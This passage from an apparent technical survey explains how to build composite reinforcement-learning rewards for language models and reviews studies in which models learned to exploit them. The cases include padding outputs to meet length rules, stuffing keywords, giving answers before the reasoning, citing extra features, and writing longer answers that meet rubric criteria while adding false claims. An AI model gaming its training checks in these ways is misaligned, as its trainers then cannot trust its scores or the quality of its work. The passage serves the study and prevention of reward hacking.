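*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on this kind of training, recommends gating secondary terms over adjusting their weights, but warns that a model learns nothing from a gate that is almost always closed. It suggests first training on worked examples, giving partial credit or starting with easier problems. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) point out that a term multiplied by correctness must not be negative. Otherwise, a correct answer with a poor style score could earn less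 than a wrong one. Their reward multiplies correctness by a second model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that a person wrote the output, which leaves no weight to tune. But a correctness gate still depends on the correctness check, and a wrong answer that passes the check collects the bonus as well.

A cap limits the total reward to a fixed value when a severe failure occurs. Unlike a gate at zero, it can give a flagged output a lower reward than an honest failure, and different failures can have different caps. Its weakness is that the reward jumps at the threshold. An output just on the acceptable side can keep nearly all its reward, so a model may learn to produce such outputs.

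The last option is to assign each prompt one reward and score all outputs for that prompt on that reward alone. In *FlowTTS-GRPO*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared this with a weighted sum when training a text-to-speech system for similarity to a speaker's voice, intelligibility and sound quality. Per-prompt assignment avoids having to put different scores on a common scale, because the group of outputs for each prompt is compared on only one score. Training improved the system, but the scores oscillated early on because different groups pulled the model in different directions. Scores improved faster and more steadily with the weighted sum, in which each term was divided by its standard deviation across the batch.

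The weight on sound quality in that sum still needed tuning. At 0.2, quality hardly improved. Raising the weight to 1.0 made quality improve faster but slowed the improvement in similarity. Wang and colleagues chose 0.4.

Per-prompt assignment also leaves room for exploitation, because a shortcut earns full reward on prompts assigned to the verifier. The check can lower the shortcut's reward only on other prompts. The share of prompts assigned to each reward acts much like a weight, so the method behaves like a weighted sum and cannot require an output to satisfy two conditions at once.

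### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a shortcut passes the verifier 95% of the time and honest work passes 40% of the time. A check catches 60% of shortcut outputs and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones, regardless of whether they pass. If the reward subtracts a penalty λ from every flagged output, the average rewards are

shortcut: 0.95 − 0.6λ

honest work: 0.40 − 0.1λ

Honest work earns more than the shortcut only if 0.5λ is greater than 0.55, so the penalty λ must exceed 1.1. A penalty of 1 cancels the whole reward for a pass, but the shortcut still earns 0.35, compared with 0.30 for honest work.

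| Treatment of flagged outputs | Shortcut | Honest work |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Subtract 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Subtract 1.1 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Subtract 2 | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| Gate: reward becomes 0 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Cap: reward is at most −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

The gate fails narrowly, because shortcuts still earn slightly more than honest work. The check misses 40% of shortcut outputs, so shortcuts earn an average of 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38. False alarms remove 10% of the reward for honest work, leaving 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.36. A gate has no weight to raise, so the designer has to improve the check or use a negative cap. Catching 63% of shortcuts instead of 60%, or cutting false alarms below 5%, would be enough.

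In general, if the shortcut passes at rate s and honest work at rate h, and the check catches a share d of shortcuts and flags a share f of honest outputs, honest work earns more when

penalty: λ > (s − h)/(d − f), provided d is greater than f

gate: (1 − d)s < (1 − f)h

The detection rate and the false alarm rate therefore matter as much as the weight. If false alarms rose from 10% to 50%, the penalty would have to rise from 1.1 to 5.5. If the check flagged honest work as often as the shortcut, no penalty would be large enough. The gate also has to catch more shortcuts when the task is harder. If honest work passed only 10% of the time, the gate would have to catch more than 90% of shortcuts.

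A penalty can also be too large. Above 4, false alarms bring the average reward for honest work below zero. An output that fails the verifier but triggers no check, such as a bland refusal, gets zero and so does better than honest work. The useful range in this example is therefore between 1.1 and 4.

These figures are based on a fixed detection rate of 60%, but a deterministic check misses the same outputs every time. If the policy learns to produce only those outputs, the shortcut again earns 0.95 with no penalty. Measuring the detection rate once, before training, is therefore not enough.

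### What GRPO does to a sum

The calculation used raw rewards, but GRPO rescales them. It adds up each output's terms, subtracts the group's average total, and divides by the standard deviation of the totals. Liu and colleagues show that the update can then reward passing two tests no more strongly than passing one. In their example, each group has two outputs, scored on two pass-or-fail tests. In one group, the first output fails both tests and the second passes one, so the totals are 0 and 1. In another, the first fails both and the second passes both, so the totals are 0 and 2. With the sample standard deviation, both groups get advantages of −0.71 and +0.71.

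GDPO normalises each reward term separately within the group and then adds the results. The first group's advantages are still ∓0.71, but the second group's are ∓1.41. Finally, it rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that they do not grow with the number of terms.

Normalising each term separately still fails to distinguish some outputs. Liu and colleagues also describe three outputs that score 1, 1, 0 on one term and 0, 0, 1 on the other. The totals are all 1, so GRPO gives each output an advantage of zero. Separate normalisation gives each output two nonzero advantages, but they are exact opposites and cancel when added with equal weights.

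Omitting the division also distinguishes the two original groups, which then get ∓0.5 and ∓1. Liu and colleagues compared all three methods by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for format. They averaged the results over five runs.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
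| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

GDPO also worked well with the length gate in the mathematics experiment. AIME accuracy reached 57.7%, above the original model's 55.4%, and 12.3% of responses were too long.

Ichihara and colleagues had earlier used the same separate normalisation to handle reward terms with different scales. If the terms are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the GRPO advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the total. Two terms with standard deviations of 1 and 5 give a total with a standard deviation of about 5.1, so their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98. The first term therefore has little effect on the update, even if the designer considers it equally important. After separate normalisation, both correlations are 0.71.

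In the Chinese translation task, separate normalisation alone limited non-Chinese outputs to 5.6%, and the judge preferred the trained model in 71.7% of comparisons, almost the same rate as for ordinary GRPO with the language penalty. Combining separate normalisation with the penalty reduced non-Chinese outputs to 0.6% and raised the preference rate to 74.0%. Ichihara and colleagues used no human raters and did not test more than two reward terms on a language task.

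Later results are less favourable to GDPO. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trained four sizes of coding model with seven reward terms. At the three smaller sizes, GDPO's average score across four benchmarks was within 0.2 percentage points of GRPO's, and at the largest it was 1.6 points higher. The paper's own method keeps the ordinary sum of the terms but divides it by a number based on the correlations between them, so that one term with a large scale cannot dominate the divisor. This method beat GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 points.

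Dividing a group's total rewards by one number, as GRPO and CorrGRPO do, changes how much the group affects the update but not the relative standing of its outputs. Normalising each term separately also changes the terms' relative weights in every group. If seven outputs score 0.80 for style and one scores 0.79, the last gets a style advantage of −2.47 (using the sample standard deviation), the same as if it had failed a test that the others passed. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for GRPO, that when the rewards in a group hardly vary, dividing by their small spread amplifies the noise in the update.

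For the same reason, the size of a penalty set at 1.1 on the raw scale stops mattering if GDPO then normalises the penalty term. If one output in a group of eight is flagged, it gets −2.47 from that term whether the penalty was 0.1 or 10, and only a weight applied after normalisation changes the term's influence. A condition that makes one term depend on another has to be applied before normalisation, as in Liu and colleagues' length reward, which is already 0 for a wrong answer.

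Giving terms equal influence also does not prioritise the important one. In Li and colleagues' experiments, training with separately normalised rewards collapsed towards the easier term, much as training with plain sums did.

### A production reward and its bad outputs

*Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of six Arabic language models, describes a composite reward used at full scale. Each training prompt pairs a request with up to five constraints, such as ending with a given word or using no commas. The reward starts from the fraction of constraints met, s, and subtracts four penalties, each between 0 and 1 before weighting:

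R = s − 0.4 × repetition − 0.3 × too short − 0.1 × too long − 0.2 × wrong language

The repetition penalty is the square of the largest of four measures, so mild repetition lowers the reward only slightly. The measures are the frequency of the most common word, repeated word sequences, duplicated sentences and how much the text can be compressed. The length penalties grow with the square of how far the answer falls below a minimum or exceeds a maximum. The penalty for short answers applies only when the answer meets at least 80% of the constraints, because a very short answer might then be a shortcut.

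Four caps then limit the reward for severe failures:

- Degenerate repetition: at most −0.5.
- An answer cut off at the token limit: at most −0.25.
- Substantial use of the wrong script: at most 0.
- Every constraint met in less than a third of the minimum length: at most 0.2.

An empty answer earns 0. The verifiers check only the text after the reasoning section, so a model cannot satisfy a keyword constraint by including the keyword only in its reasoning.

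The formula can illustrate the last design step, scoring hand-made outputs. Suppose a prompt has four constraints and a minimum length of 50 words. The scores below are for imagined answers and do not come from *Jais 3*.

| Answer | Before caps | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant, 60 words, three constraints met | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 words, all constraints met | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| 17 words, all constraints met | 0.87 | 0.87 |
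| One phrase repeated throughout, all constraints met | 0.60 | −0.50 |
| Varied but irrelevant, 60 words, all constraints met | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The repetition row shows why the reward needs caps as well as penalties. Without the cap, the repeated phrase would score higher than an honest answer that met half its constraints. The longer of the two short answers has seven more words, which take it past a threshold and raise the reward from 0.20 to 0.87. The irrelevant answer gets full marks because no term measures relevance to the request. The Japanese rap reward had the same gap, which let meaningless couplets score well. If a model found this shortcut, the designer would need to add a relevance check.

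GRPO compares outputs within a group, so a bad output has to score below the honest answers the model is likely to write for the same prompt, not just score low. The 17-word answer would fail this test against the first row.

The test set should also include good outputs, to check whether the reward wrongly penalizes them. For two other tasks, grammatical analysis and adding vowel marks to Arabic text, the developers of Jais 3 scored each reference answer against itself and discarded prompts whose reference scored below 0.99. They also removed translated prompts whose verifier would have rejected a correct Arabic response, for example because it still expected an English keyword. The repetition penalty ignores text that the prompt asks the model to repeat, and the language penalty does not apply to code.

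Reinforcement learning raised scores on Arabic instruction following by an average of 7 percentage points across the six models. The largest model's accuracy on one benchmark rose from 83.7% to between 94% and 95%. That benchmark uses the same verifiers as some of the training data, so the rise reflects compliance with the constraints more than the quality of the answers.

Repetitive loops fell from 1.2% of outputs to 0.6% on average during reinforcement learning. The low final rate is not due to the reward alone, because an earlier training stage had already cut loops from 13.8% to 1.2% by making the token that starts a loop less likely. A shortcut that is rare at the start has few chances to be rewarded, so it can be worth suppressing a known shortcut before reinforcement learning begins.

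### When two terms conflict

The terms of a composite reward can also conflict. In *Studying the Korean Word-Chain Game with RLVR*, Rho (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a game in which each word must begin with the last syllable of the previous one. But by convention, certain Korean syllables change at the start of a word, so *ryo*, for example, becomes *yo*. After *goryo*, the model should answer with a word such as *yoaek*, because *ryoaek* is not in the dictionary.

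The first reward gave one point for an exact syllable match and another if the matching word was also a noun. A repeated word set the reward to −1. Read literally, these rules gave the invalid *ryoaek* one point and the valid *yoaek* none. Rho corrected this by also accepting the changed syllable, which made *yoaek* worth two points. Failures on the sound rule still did not start to decline until about halfway through the 4,000 training steps.

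The model kept copying the syllable even where it should have changed it, because the exact match is much easier to learn and works for most words. Under GRPO, if all four outputs in a group begin with *ryo* and none is a noun, each earns one point and every advantage is zero. The two-point answer has no effect because the model never produces it. Rho changed the sizes of the rewards without success, which is unsurprising because four equal scores stay equal at any scale.

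A curriculum, or planned order of training examples, helped. In the first stage, the model saw only words to which the sound rule applied, so updates from ordinary words no longer reinforced copying. The second stage used all the examples, with a larger share of sound-rule words than before the curriculum. The model then learned the sound rule quickly. It did worse on the basic rule at first, but its failures on that rule fell sharply once ordinary words returned.

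Two further penalties had mixed results. Subtracting 0.5 when the model began its answer with a syllable from the middle of the previous word roughly halved that error, although other violations of the basic rule rose slightly. The −1 penalty for repeating a word seemed to have no effect. Rho suspects that the model rarely repeated words during training and so rarely triggered the penalty. Repetition did occur in the longer games used for testing.

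Training in stages has its own risks. The developers of Jais 3 compared a mixture of five skills with a sequence that trained the same skills one at a time, using the same amount of data for each. The sequence began with instruction following, and within 120 updates the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems had fallen by about 13 percentage points. A later mathematics stage recovered only part of the loss, and the model finished about 10 points below its starting score. The mixture left that score almost unchanged. The developers ran each version once and tried only one order. Unlike this sequence, Rho's second stage kept the sound-rule examples in the mixture while the model learned the rest of the game.

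## Testing whether a composite reward reduces exploitation

Scoring hand-made outputs shows how a reward treats the shortcuts its designer has thought of. Only training shows which outputs the model will learn, so testing a composite reward means comparing training runs. A fair comparison has four requirements:

- All runs use the same starting model, training data and number of updates.
- For each term in the reward, there is a run with it and a run without it.
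- Each version runs several times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine which outputs the software samples.
- Something other than the training reward measures the outcome.

If a designer adds two penalties at once and exploitation falls, either penalty may be responsible. If every run includes the same penalty, as in the Japanese rap study, nobody can tell what the model would have done without it.

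Repeated runs matter because the same training setup can give quite different results. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model twice with the same reward, and the two runs scored 0.838 and 0.905 on new cases. A researcher who ran each version of a reward only once could easily mistake a gap of that size for the effect of a penalty.

The most important part of the test is measuring exploitation independently of the check used in training. Suppose 20 of every 100 outputs are shortcuts, and the training check catches and penalizes 12 of them. If training replaces those 12 with shortcuts that the check misses, the flagged rate falls from 12% to zero while the true rate stays at 20%. A researcher who used the same check to measure exploitation would wrongly conclude that the penalty had eliminated it.

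Few published tests meet all four requirements. The train-puzzle experiment by Helff and colleagues came close, but the researchers ran each version only once.

### Penalties for early answers and misplaced reasoning

Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, targeted the early answers and misplaced reasoning that Zhang and colleagues had found in medical questions. The composite reward subtracts a penalty for each:

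R = binary reward − 0.5 × answer penalty − 0.3 × structure penalty

The binary reward is 1 for a right answer in the correct format, 0 for a wrong answer in the correct format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The published definition gives no value for a right answer in the wrong format, although a successful shortcut often produces one.

The answer penalty uses a sentence-embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program compares the whole reasoning trace with phrases such as "the correct answer is" and takes the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match. The penalty equals this similarity if it exceeds a threshold and is zero otherwise. A right answer with a similarity of 0.8 loses 0.4 and keeps 0.6. That loss is enough to discourage the shortcut if the check catches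 it reliably and the shortcut passes only slightly more often than honest work.

The structure penalty is a fixed amount that applies when the number of words before the reasoning tag exceeds a limit.

Both penalties have thresholds, so they can be exploited in the same way as a pass threshold. If the limit is 50 words, the model can write 50 words before the tag without penalty. The answer check also ignores where in the trace a phrase occurs, so it could penalize a genuine derivation that naturally ends with "We can conclude the answer is", one of the listed phrases. If a trace instead gives the answer in its first sentence and continues with a page of medical explanation, the trace as a whole may not resemble any of the phrases closely enough to trigger the penalty.

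Tarek and Beheshti trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, on 1,000 four-option questions from medical licensing exams. They used REINFORCE with a second network to estimate the expected reward. They tested each model on 200 questions from the same source and 200 health questions from another benchmark, MMLU-Pro. "Flagged" in the table means an output triggered at least one of the two checks.

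| Model | Exam accuracy | Exam outputs flagged | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 41% | 3% | 18% | 30% |
| Llama, no penalties | 41% | 11% | 20% | 32% |
| Llama, with penalties | 42% | 6% | 15% | 36% |
| Qwen, untrained | 10% | 60% | 12% | 57% |
| Qwen, no penalties | 34% | 23% | 19% | 45% |
| Qwen, with penalties | 40% | 5% | 19% | 20% |

Qwen's flagged rate fell on both sets by too much for the choice of test questions to explain. The evidence for Llama is much weaker. Its drop from 11% to 6% is a difference of ten questions, which could be chance, and its flagged rate on MMLU-Pro rose slightly. Tarek and Beheshti suggest that MMLU-Pro requires broader knowledge. That could explain the lower accuracy, but it is less clear why it would make a model put its reasoning in the wrong place.

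The experiment does not meet three of the four requirements. No run used only one of the penalties. The paper gives no results for separate seeds. The spreads it reports for Qwen's flagged rates mostly match the variation between single outputs, not between training runs. The same two checks determined both the penalties and the flagged rate.

It is unclear whether the comparison models, which were trained without penalties, had any reinforcement learning. The paper says at one point that they had RLVR training, but its detailed description mentions only supervised training on written examples. If they had no reinforcement learning, the table shows the combined effect of reinforcement learning and the penalties.

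A further comparison varied the thresholds. The checks flagged 13% of outputs without the composite reward and 2% with it. Nearly all of the 13% had too much text before the tag. Early answers made up at most 1% of outputs even without a penalty, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about whether the answer penalty works.

Tarek and Beheshti also had two language models, GPT-4o and MedGemma, score responses to 50 questions. These outside judges could have met the fourth requirement, but the paper reports only how closely their scores correlated, not the scores themselves. For the model with penalties, the correlation was 0.02 on format and 0.00 on reward hacking. A correlation near zero can mean that the judges disagreed or that one of them gave almost every response the same score, and neither supports a claim that exploitation fell.

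Fifteen people with college degrees but no clinical expertise then compared ten pairs of responses, giving 150 judgements. They preferred the Llama model trained with penalties in 74 cases and the untrained Llama in 25, liked both in 35 and neither in 16. Because the comparison was with an untrained model, the preference could come from any part of the training. On the exam questions, the checks had flagged the untrained model less often than the one with penalties, so the raters were probably responding to something other than the two shortcuts.

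### Training against a known true score

Most researchers can't measure exploitation exactly because they have no perfect score to compare the training reward with. Arunkumar and colleagues built a task that has one. A small program decides whether an AI agent may use a tool, based on ten features such as the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations. The model must explain a decision by citing the features that caused it. The features can combine in only 124,416 ways, so another program can check them all and find which features determine each decision.

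The true score combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of a sufficient set of reasons that the explanation covers. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

with deductions for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. Suppose three features determine a decision. Citing exactly those three scores 1. Citing eight features, including the three, has perfect recall but a precision of 3/8, so it scores 0.55.

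The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the true score and, in separate runs, on seven degraded versions of it. They computed the true score for every output in every run. Before training, they measured how often each verifier scored the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half. The model started with a true score of 0.731 on access rules held out from training. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two seeds.

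| Training reward | Prefers the worse explanation | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Decision only | 50.4% | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency of the cited features | 20.8% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 13.2% | 0.692 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 14.3% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Similar features merged | 3.0% | 0.844, 0.806 |
| One access rule missing | 2.3–4.2% | 0.875, 0.840 |
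| Language model reads the citations | 9.0% | 0.865 |

The figure of 9.0% comes from a similar test on the training rules, so it is not strictly comparable with the others.

The decision-only reward, the usual RLVR design, ranked explanations no better than chance. The model already stated the right decision almost every time, so the reward reached its maximum within a few steps and 137 of the 150 updates provided no training signal. The true score ended slightly below where it began. In a later repetition with a different seed, the reward stayed near its maximum while the true score ended 0.094 below that of the model trained on the exact reward. A model can therefore still change after its reward saturates.

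The sufficiency reward did more damage. It measures how well the cited features determine the decision, and citing extra features never lowers it. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. In the first run, the model ended with a sufficiency score of 0.940 on the test cases and a true score of 0.667. Under the exact reward, the number of cited features fell from 5.3 to 3.9 in one run and stayed at about four in the other.

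The recall-only reward comes closest here to testing a single term, because it is the true score without the precision part. The model scored 0.838 and 0.905 with precision included, but 0.692 without it, when it also cited more features. This is good evidence that one well-chosen term can block a specific exploit. However, the program computed precision without error, an advantage few penalties have. The comparison also favours the exact reward, because it was both the training reward and the outcome measure, although the researchers tested it on new access rules.

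Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the main experiment with different software, two models and several training set-ups. In all ten sufficiency runs, the model finished below the matching one trained on the exact reward, and in seven the gap was more than twice its standard error. The gaps ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, all smaller than the average of 0.218 in the original runs. None of the explanations they tested, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, accounted for this difference. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, although its direction is well supported.

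The preliminary check on pairs of explanations helped predict which rewards would cause harm. In the original runs, the damage grew with the share of pairs ranked wrongly, and it grew about 2.3 times as fast for verifiers that overrated explanations as for those that underrated them. A verifier that overrates explanations can reward flaws such as padding, which the model then learns, while one that underrates them mostly wastes good examples. The repetitions also showed more damage from verifiers that overrated explanations, but the results were too imprecise to confirm the ratio.

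The language model did well, but this was in one run, and it only had to identify which features an explanation cited. The program then computed the score as usual. Identifying cited features is much easier than judging whether an explanation is good.

A transfer test on real access rules shows that even an accurate outcome measure can hide an exploit. The model trained on sufficiency still cited nearly every feature, with a recall of 0.965 and a precision of only 0.702. Its combined score was 0.779, the highest of any version tested, because citing features indiscriminately scores well on those rules. A fair test should therefore report the parts of a combined measure as well as the total.

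### When the model exploits the added terms

Every term added to a reward is also a proxy that a model can exploit. The simplest demonstration is a small experiment with a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics problems. The experimenter compared rewards for correct format alone, accuracy alone, and a weighted sum of the two.

| Training reward | Correct format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
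| Format only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Accuracy only | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| 0.7 × accuracy + 0.3 × format | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

Training on the format reward alone improved formatting but nearly destroyed the model's ability to solve the problems. Training on the sum of the format and accuracy rewards improved both formatting and accuracy, with almost the same gain in accuracy as the accuracy reward alone. So a reward term that does severe damage on its own can be harmless when combined with one that protects performance on the main task.

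This experiment is better designed than many larger ones because it tests each term separately and uses different rules to reward accuracy and to measure it. The reward accepted the right number anywhere in the output, while the measure in the table counted only the last number. The difference matters because a number in the middle of a calculation can match the answer by chance. In a sample of 500 outputs, 30% of those that met the reward's rule did not have the right final answer. The experiment's main weakness is that each version ran once, on a very small model.

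#### Rewarding the structure of an argument

Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, give a similar account of a more elaborate reward term. They wanted to reward well-constructed reasoning, so they trained a small classifier to label each sentence as a claim, evidence, a hedge or one of five other types. Fixed rules then score the labels and their order. For example, evidence followed by a claim raises the score, and consecutive hedges lower it.

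Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on this score alone shrank its reasoning to a single claim with minimal evidence and no hedging. This is unsurprising because the score is based on averages and proportions, so a short trace with one well-formed claim can score as well as a long argument and has fewer chances for error.

They next added a reward for length. The traces stayed long and well structured, but their content became factually irrelevant. Neither reward term depended on whether the reasoning was relevant to the problem. Both patterns subsided only after they added a reward for the correct answer.

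The weights help to explain why the full version worked. A correct answer earns 2 points. Structure can earn at most 1, and the length reward rises with the number of sentences but stays below 1. A wrong answer therefore always scores less than a right one, and structure and length can change the ranking only among right answers or among wrong ones.

Kim and Yang describe the failures as preliminary observations and do not say how often they occurred. Their main experiment is more precise, but it measures accuracy rather than exploitation. With rewards for accuracy and length, the model solved 77.9% of problems on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Adding the structure term raised this to 84.7%. On a set of science questions not used in training, the gain was smaller, from 57.9% to 59.9%. The two versions differ only in the structure term, so the comparison is a fair test of its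 effect on accuracy, except that Kim and Yang report no repeat runs.

#### Filling space

Models can earn a length reward by padding their outputs. In *Chart-RVR*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025) trained small vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, to answer questions about charts. An output earned a point if it was between 150 and 400 tokens long. Some models reached the minimum by adding newline characters or repeating the same step. The researchers warn that this can make training collapse suddenly and never recover, since the padded outputs still earn the point.

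The revised reward gives half a point starting at 100 tokens, so the model can lengthen its reasoning gradually. It also drops to zero if an output contains more than five newlines in a row. The newline rule addresses only one of the two kinds of padding, because repeated sentences don't trigger it. The paper does not compare the amount of padding before and after the changes, so their effect on padding is unknown.

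Its tests of the other reward terms do include such comparisons, but only for accuracy. A Qwen model trained on accuracy, format and length answered 38.9% of questions correctly on EvoChart, a set of unfamiliar charts. Adding rewards for naming the type of chart and reconstructing its data table raised this to 51.7%, and adding a reward for resembling reference reasoning raised it to 53.4%. The additional terms evidently helped the model read charts. But every one of these runs included the length reward, so we can't tell from them whether its benefits outweighed the problems it caused.

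#### Matching keywords

A check meant to prevent fabrication can have the opposite effect. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen models of four sizes to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. They compared three rewards:

- **Outcome only** scores whether the model answered or refused. Refusing a dangerous question earns 3 points and answering a harmless one earns 1.5, with equal losses for the wrong choice.
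- **Answer-aware** adds credit for words that also occur in a reference answer, and reduces the rewards for refusing.
- **Evidence-aware** adds credit for naming things in the image, and a penalty for words found neither in the reference answer nor in a list of the image's contents.

A much larger Qwen model, which supplied none of these rewards, then judged the outputs. It labelled an output as reward hacking if, for instance, the model that wrote it refused a harmless question or ignored the user's request.

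| Model size | Outcome only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The answer-aware reward helped at every size. It both added the reference answer and changed the points for refusing, so the experiment does not show how much each change contributed.

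The evidence terms made exploitation slightly more common at every size. Yao and colleagues attribute this to keyword stuffing, in which the model names objects without using them to answer the question. Their formula does allow this. The list for an average image has 19 entries. If each is a single word, naming them all adds 0.75 points, while the length penalty subtracts only 0.19. The extra words also weaken the penalty for unsupported words, because that penalty depends on the share of the output that is unsupported, which shrinks as the model adds approved words.

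The increases are small, however, at 7 to 11 of the 320 test questions each, and the paper mentions no repeat runs. Chance is a less likely explanation because the increase appeared at all four model sizes. The smallest model also showed a larger increase, from 30.6% to 36.7%, when it was trained and tested on a mixture that included ambiguous questions, which makes chance less likely still. The proposed cause is less certain than the increase, because the judge's instructions concern needless refusals and generic answers, not lists of objects, and the paper does not count how often the models listed objects.

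The researchers also tried a better evidence check on a separate task about charts, replacing the keywords with a language model that judged whether each response was grounded in the image. Exploitation fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that the reliability of the check determines whether evidence rewards help. That is plausible, but the two experiments used different tasks as well as different checks. The chart experiment also seems to have used the same Qwen model for the training reward and the final verdicts. If so, its measure of exploitation was not independent of the reward. A direct test would compare both checks on the same task and use a different model for the final verdicts.

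One of their measures would be useful in any such test because it helps to separate failures that training rewarded from failures that the original model already had. For each question, they compare the trained model's output with the output from before reinforcement learning, and keep only the cases where the training reward rates the new output higher. They then calculate what share of these new outputs is exploitative. If that share is larger than the share among all outputs, the gains in reward are concentrated on exploitative outputs. This happened in several of their runs, including some with the answer-aware reward.

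### Correct checks on an incomplete list

A specification error occurs when the reward omits something the designer wants, and more accurate checks cannot fix it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates these errors from the verifier's mistakes.

They trained models to answer open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as mentioning a particular side effect. A language model, rather than a fixed program, decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. This reward has the same form as a composite of many pass-or-fail checks.

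The researchers measured the verifier's mistakes using a panel of three stronger models from different companies, none of which took part in training. At regular intervals, they identified the criteria that the training verifier newly marked as satisfied by an answer, and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

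The two verifiers made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but the weaker one made about seven times as many. They often accepted an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. In other cases, they credited a claim that the answer only implied, or accepted an answer that was on topic but lacked the specific point required.

In medicine, the better verifier agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria before training. After training, the panel members compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not. The judges were the same in both comparisons, so errors by the training verifier cannot explain the reversal.

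Their ratings without the rubric, on a seven-point scale, show what had changed:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics help explain this pattern. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting. Less than 9% went to criteria that checked whether claims were true or penalised unwanted content. During training, the share of the first kind that answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

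This resembles the padding that Arunkumar and colleagues found with the recall-only reward. In both studies, the reward gave credit for including the right things but little or no penalty for including the wrong ones. For access rules, a precision term corrected the imbalance because a program could identify every irrelevant feature. An equivalent term is much harder to write for medical answers because no one can list every way an answer might be wrong or misleading.

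Replacing the weak verifier with the more accurate strong one still reduced the drop in overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. These figures come from one training run per setting, and the judges are language models that may share some preferences with the verifiers. The link between the rubrics' emphasis and the decline in quality is only a correlation. Mahmoud and colleagues propose testing it by changing the weights or adding criteria for specific faults, then retraining.

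## Rewarding varied outputs

Most reward terms score each output on its own, so a policy that solves a task in many ways scores the same as one that always gives the same accepted answer. A diversity term compares outputs with each other and rewards differences or penalizes repetition. Developers use such terms mainly to stop a model from losing correct solutions during training. Whether they also prevent exploitation depends largely on how many different incorrect outputs the verifier accepts.

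### Four places where repetition can occur

| Place | Example | Term aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Within one output | *toku toku toku* | Penalty for repeated words or phrases |
| Between parts of an output | Two lines with the same ending | Penalty for overlap between the endings |
| Among samples for one prompt | Eight copies of one couplet about fire | Bonus for distance from the other samples |
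| Across prompts | The same couplet for "burn" and "iris" | Measure of how far outputs depend on the prompt |

A reward term that targets repetition in one place usually misses it elsewhere. Suppose a lyric model writes the same fluent couplet for every theme, and the couplet repeats no phrase and has two different line endings. Neither a penalty for repeated phrases nor the penalty on line endings in the Japanese rap reward would lower the model's score.

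Under GRPO, a bonus for distance among samples can slow a collapse while alternatives still appear in the samples, but it can't reverse a complete collapse. When all eight samples are identical, the distance between them is zero and they earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero.

Now suppose the model has twenty safe couplets and picks one at random whatever the theme. Two samples for the same prompt differ 95% of the time, so the distance bonus is close to its maximum, yet no output has anything to do with its prompt. *RAGEN-2* calls this template collapse and separates the two kinds of variety with an identity from information theory:

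H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

*RAGEN-2* uses X for the prompt and Z for the model's reasoning, but Z can be any output. H(Z) is the total variety, H(Z | X) is the variety within a prompt, and I(X; Z) is how much an output reveals about its prompt. A model that picks evenly among the twenty safe couplets, whatever the theme, has log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits of variety within each prompt and zero bits of dependence on it. A model that writes one apt couplet for each of a thousand themes has zero bits of variety within each prompt and about 10 bits of dependence. A distance bonus favours the first model because it rewards variety within a prompt.

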